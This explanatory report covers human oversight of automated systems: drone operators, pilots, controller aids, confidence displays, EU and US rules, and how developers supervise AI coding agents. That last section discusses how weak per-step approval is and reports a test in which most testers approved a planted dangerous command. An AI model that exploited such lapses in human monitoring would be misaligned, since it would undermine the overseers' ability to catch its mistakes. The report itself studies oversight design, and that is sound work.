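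The analysts find that the recommendation the controller reads might keep changing, make no sense, or take too long to understand. They conclude that a controller who often can't understand the tool may start ignoring it or follow it without understanding. These problems could come from traffic unlike anything the designers planned for, or from a sequence that changes with every small change in the data. For unfamiliar traffic, designers could add a warning or a safety margin around the conditions they expect, though Larwood and colleagues admit it can be hard to detect when a system is near its limits. Employers could train controllers and watch for unusual patterns in how often they accept the tool's advice.

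Unlike an accuracy test, the method makes engineers consider the person's response as well as the machine's error. But the example is invented, and there is no comparison showing that teams using the method find more failures than teams that don't. The method also focuses on exchanges between people and machines. The Gettysburg's outgoing watch failed to tell other people about a fault, and engineers would find that problem only if they added handovers between people to their diagram.

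### Directing a pilot's attention

Even a good instruction doesn't help an operator who is looking elsewhere when the sign appears. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention when software flies the aircraft in combat. Participants flew in real aerial combat manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to be in control, and did other combat tasks at the same time, with and without the system. The researchers measured participants' gaze, head posture, task performance, perceived workload and trust in the autonomy.

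Task performance and trust rose, and workload fell, when pilots used the attention system. This is encouraging because closer monitoring usually leaves a pilot less time for other tasks. But more trust is an improvement only if the autonomy was reliable enough to justify it, and a pilot can do better at other tasks by neglecting to monitor the autonomy. The most useful further test would be to make the autonomy fail unexpectedly and see whether pilots with the attention system notice sooner than pilots without it.

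### When a confidence display misleads

Many designers would also show the operator how sure the machine is of its answer. If the display is well calibrated, answers marked 90% are right 90% of the time:

P(correct | display reads s) = s

Calibration alone doesn't make a display useful. For the invented drone, a display that always read 84% would be perfectly calibrated, but unlike one that changed with the link, it would never help anyone decide when to step in.

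A machine's confidence score can also be wrong. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested how people respond when it is. Twenty-eight people, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four drones against enemy air defences. In each of four missions, they classified five contacts as real targets or decoys. The tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a score from 0 to 100%, and participants were supposed to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some scores false. Participants could check a score against each drone's own readings, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

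On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions where the scores were accurate throughout or at the start, and 2.37 in the two where they were false throughout or at the start. Participants also classified more contacts correctly in the first pair. So they noticed bad scores, as expected, since they got feedback every time. An operator who attacks a decoy in a real war may not find out that it was a decoy.

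When accuracy changed partway through a mission, trust didn't change significantly. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors people's trust. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the mission that began well had three accurate scores out of five and the one that began badly had two. The paper also gives different orders of true and false scores in its table and its text for two of the missions.

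An earlier experiment supports the idea better. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, had 28 people direct simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors. Suggested flight paths alternated between good and poor every three minutes, so every mission had equal amounts of both. People were still significantly more likely to reject good suggestions in missions that had begun with poor ones. An operator whose confidence display is accurate early in the day may be slow to notice when it becomes inaccurate.

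Confidence scores are most misleading when the cause of the error also affects the score. Suppose that in testing, 90 of every 100 contacts scoring above 80% were real radars. The enemy then sets up 60 decoys that emit the same signals and also score above 80%. Now only 90 of 160 high-scoring contacts are real (56%), but the display looks the same. Individual drones' readings wouldn't help if the decoys deceived all their sensors in the same way. A useful check has to come from different evidence, such as a camera if the score depends on radio signals.

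Operators need to know the conditions in which a machine's confidence scores have been accurate, just as they need to know the conditions in which the machine itself has been accurate. In conditions nobody has tested, it would be safer for the display to read "untested" than to show a score.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Each additional drone adds its own signs for the operator to watch. Hartzler and colleagues cite earlier research which found that one person could actively control at most four drones. With more than four, the drones waited too long for instructions or the operator lost track of what was happening.

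The study's participants flew some missions with four drones and others with eight. They set each drone's route by marking points on a map, then used the drones to deliver supplies to any survivors they found.

| | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors found | 91% | 83% |
| Interactions with each drone in 12 minutes | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Average time between interactions with a drone | 84 seconds | 135 seconds |
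| Total interactions | 34 | 43 |
| Total deliveries | 14.7 | 15.8 |

Doubling the number of drones increased people's total interactions by only a quarter and produced about one more delivery. On average, people used only seven of the eight drones to deliver supplies. The operator, not the number of drones, seems to have limited the work.

But the search area also nearly doubled in the eight-drone missions while the number of survivors stayed the same, so they were harder to find. Hartzler and colleagues think this probably explains much of the drop from 91% to 83%. The share of survivors who received supplies didn't differ significantly. The experiment is better evidence of how thinly people spread their attention than of a particular maximum.

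The maximum depends on how much attention each drone needs. If a drone can work alone for N seconds and then needs I seconds of attention, one person can look after about

1 + N ÷ I

drones, a number that researchers call fan-out. If a drone needs 30 seconds of attention after every 90 seconds alone, the limit is four. If it can work alone for 210 seconds, the limit is eight. Better onboard autonomy raises the number, as long as operators don't need the extra time to check what the drones did.

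Fan-out is an average, so it doesn't account for several drones needing help at once. This will happen often if each drone's link degrades 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Drones per pilot | Average number with a degraded link | Chance that two or more are degraded at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 50% |

A pilot with eight drones would spend half the flight with at least two degraded links. A procedure that works for one fading link in 40 seconds could easily fail for two. A shared relay would be worse, because it would degrade all eight links together. Someone supervising several machines therefore needs fallbacks that work without their input, and a rule for which machine to deal with first.

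The US Air Force has not decided how many drone wingmen one pilot will direct. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that past proposals have ranged from three to eight per fighter. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the service's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected. He said operators already face an overwhelming mental load, and the decisions left to them must be simple and intuitive, like using a phone.

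Cropsey's warning is a judgement from experience, not a measurement, but it fits the laboratory evidence. His remedy carries a risk, because a designer simplifying a display can remove information the pilot needs to recognise a failure. If the screen shows only a green symbol for each drone, the pilot can't see that one drone's picture is a minute old. It is better to keep any reading that would change what the pilot does and remove the others. The display would still show the age of the picture, but could leave out a drone's exact engine temperature until it became a problem.

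Designers can also measure when a pilot has lost track of a drone. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, asked pilots where particular drones were as the number under their control increased, and timed how long they took to look at the right place. This is more informative than asking pilots whether eight drones felt manageable, because a pilot who has forgotten one may feel fine.

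### What experienced users of AI agents do

Programmers now face a similar problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that can use software tools, for example to run commands or change files. One way to supervise an agent is to approve each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of every action by default.

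| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acted without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and the next time the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work on its own and interrupt it when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every step.

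The interruption figures fit that account but don't establish it. Experienced users' turns may contain more actions. If a new user's turn has 10 actions and an experienced user's has 30, a new user who interrupts 5% of turns steps in once per 200 actions, and an experienced user who interrupts 9% steps in once per 333, which is less often per action. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the common reasons had much to do with preventing harm. The experienced group also excludes people who gave up on the agent early.

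People do step-by-step approval badly, which strengthens the case for dropping it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, so the company ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

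Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like complacency developing within hours, though some of the decline may arise because testers who click through quickly reach 50 requests sooner. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Programmers might be more careful with their own files, but they would need to be far more careful to match the automated check.

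Having people review every command as well would have added almost nothing. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. But the check's 89% hit rate doesn't measure how many harmless commands it blocks, which affects whether users will put up with it. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when it runs for longer, yet it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

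Users seem to pay more attention when the question is worth their time. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users probably rejected many of those plans out of preference, not because they had caught an error. But a plan is short, comes before any damage is done, and calls for knowledge that the user has and the agent may lack, so it is a sensible place for human judgement.

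Other research on programmers has similar findings. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and 2 only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get through review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that oversight begins when developers configure the agent and plan its work, long before there is anything to approve. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers wrote what they learned about an agent's mistakes into lasting instructions for it. These instructions can preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when one person hands over to another, but somebody has to check that they still suit the latest model.

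*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting an agent take low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting certain others. The agent would also show what an action was going to change and keep a way to undo it. Users have much more time to notice a mistake if they can reverse it. The paper also found that most developers considered supervision demanding even when their overall workload fell, so managers should allow time for it.

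Fewer approvals can mean better-placed oversight if the user still reviews the plan, a reliable check covers routine actions, and someone closely reviews any action that can't be undone. But they can also mean less oversight. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Among businesses and developers who build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step of a complex task is impractical, but unless people review such work in some other way, they supervise the agent least where its mistakes are hardest to find.

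### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what a provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
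- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

This covers most of what an operator needs for the fading datalink. "Capacities and limitations" could include the conditions in which the system fails, and detecting faults requires some sign of them. The article doesn't specify how much time an overseer must have, and too little time can make the other abilities useless. Stopping in a safe state is also harder for a flying drone than for an office program, because the drone has to go somewhere.

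For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The second person adds much less protection if both see the machine's answer and are inclined to agree with it.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that have their own safety laws. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, so it will not cover drone wingmen.

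Article 14 of the AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences and question whether awareness of the bias is enough. Their doubt fits the earlier finding that a warning alone did little to help students notice an automated aid's first missed fault. A provider could meet an awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, but that would probably have little effect on operators.

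The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, in the version issued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. The directive also calls for training that helps operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The reference to realistic conditions is a useful addition to what the European text covers, because a weapon's limits under jamming may be very different from its limits in a quiet test.

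The directive's original 2012 version also covered lost communications links. If an uncrewed vehicle carries a weapon meant to attack only targets a person has chosen, the weapon must not choose new ones when communications fail, because nobody can supervise that dangerous decision.

The requirements for a weapon depend on whether it counts as autonomous, which is disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), though the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

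### The case for engineering the weakness out

Many safety engineers would object to starting with human oversight, because they usually try to remove a hazard if possible, then guard against it, and only then rely on warnings and training. The AI Act follows a similar order. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible before turning to other controls, information and training. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met.

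Good evidence supports the objection. Boeing relied on pilots to counter a false MCAS activation when it could have made the software compare two sensors, as it did after the crashes. The Gettysburg's crew had to allow for faults in an identification system that the Navy later spent millions correcting. Manufacturers also have an incentive to rely on operators, who then do the extra work and take much of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

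An operator's response also has many ways to fail. The sign has to appear, the operator has to notice it in time, understand it and choose the right action, and the action has to work. If each of these five things happens 95% of the time, independently of the others, the operator prevents only

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of the failures. An engineering change that removed 80% of them would do better, and nobody would have to stay alert for it. Attention is limited too. An operator who spends three seconds a minute on each of ten known weaknesses has used up half of every minute.

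But engineers can't remove every weakness. A radio signal will always fade behind a mountain, and an enemy who can't jam one frequency will try another. Fixes can also create new failures. MCAS was itself a fix, which Boeing added because the 737 MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The main reason for having an operator is that they can sometimes deal with a situation no designer imagined.

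An engineering fix should come first when the operator would have too little time to respond, when the failure gives no warning sign, or when it is so rare that operators will be out of practice. Crashes into the ground meet the first condition. A dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones comes close to the third, and the testers' results show how little to expect from people in that case. Leaving a weakness to the operator makes more sense when the warning sign is clear, there is plenty of time, and the operator has a good alternative. The hypothetical drone's fading link meets all three of these conditions as long as its operator can postpone the task. If the operator couldn't, the case for a better radio would be much stronger.

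Operators often have to manage a weakness while engineers work on a repair. This is reasonable for a few weeks, but a workaround can easily become permanent once crews get used to it, and the repair then loses its urgency. Each workaround should therefore have an expiry date, after which the machine should be grounded unless someone with authority renews the workaround in writing and explains why the repair isn't finished.
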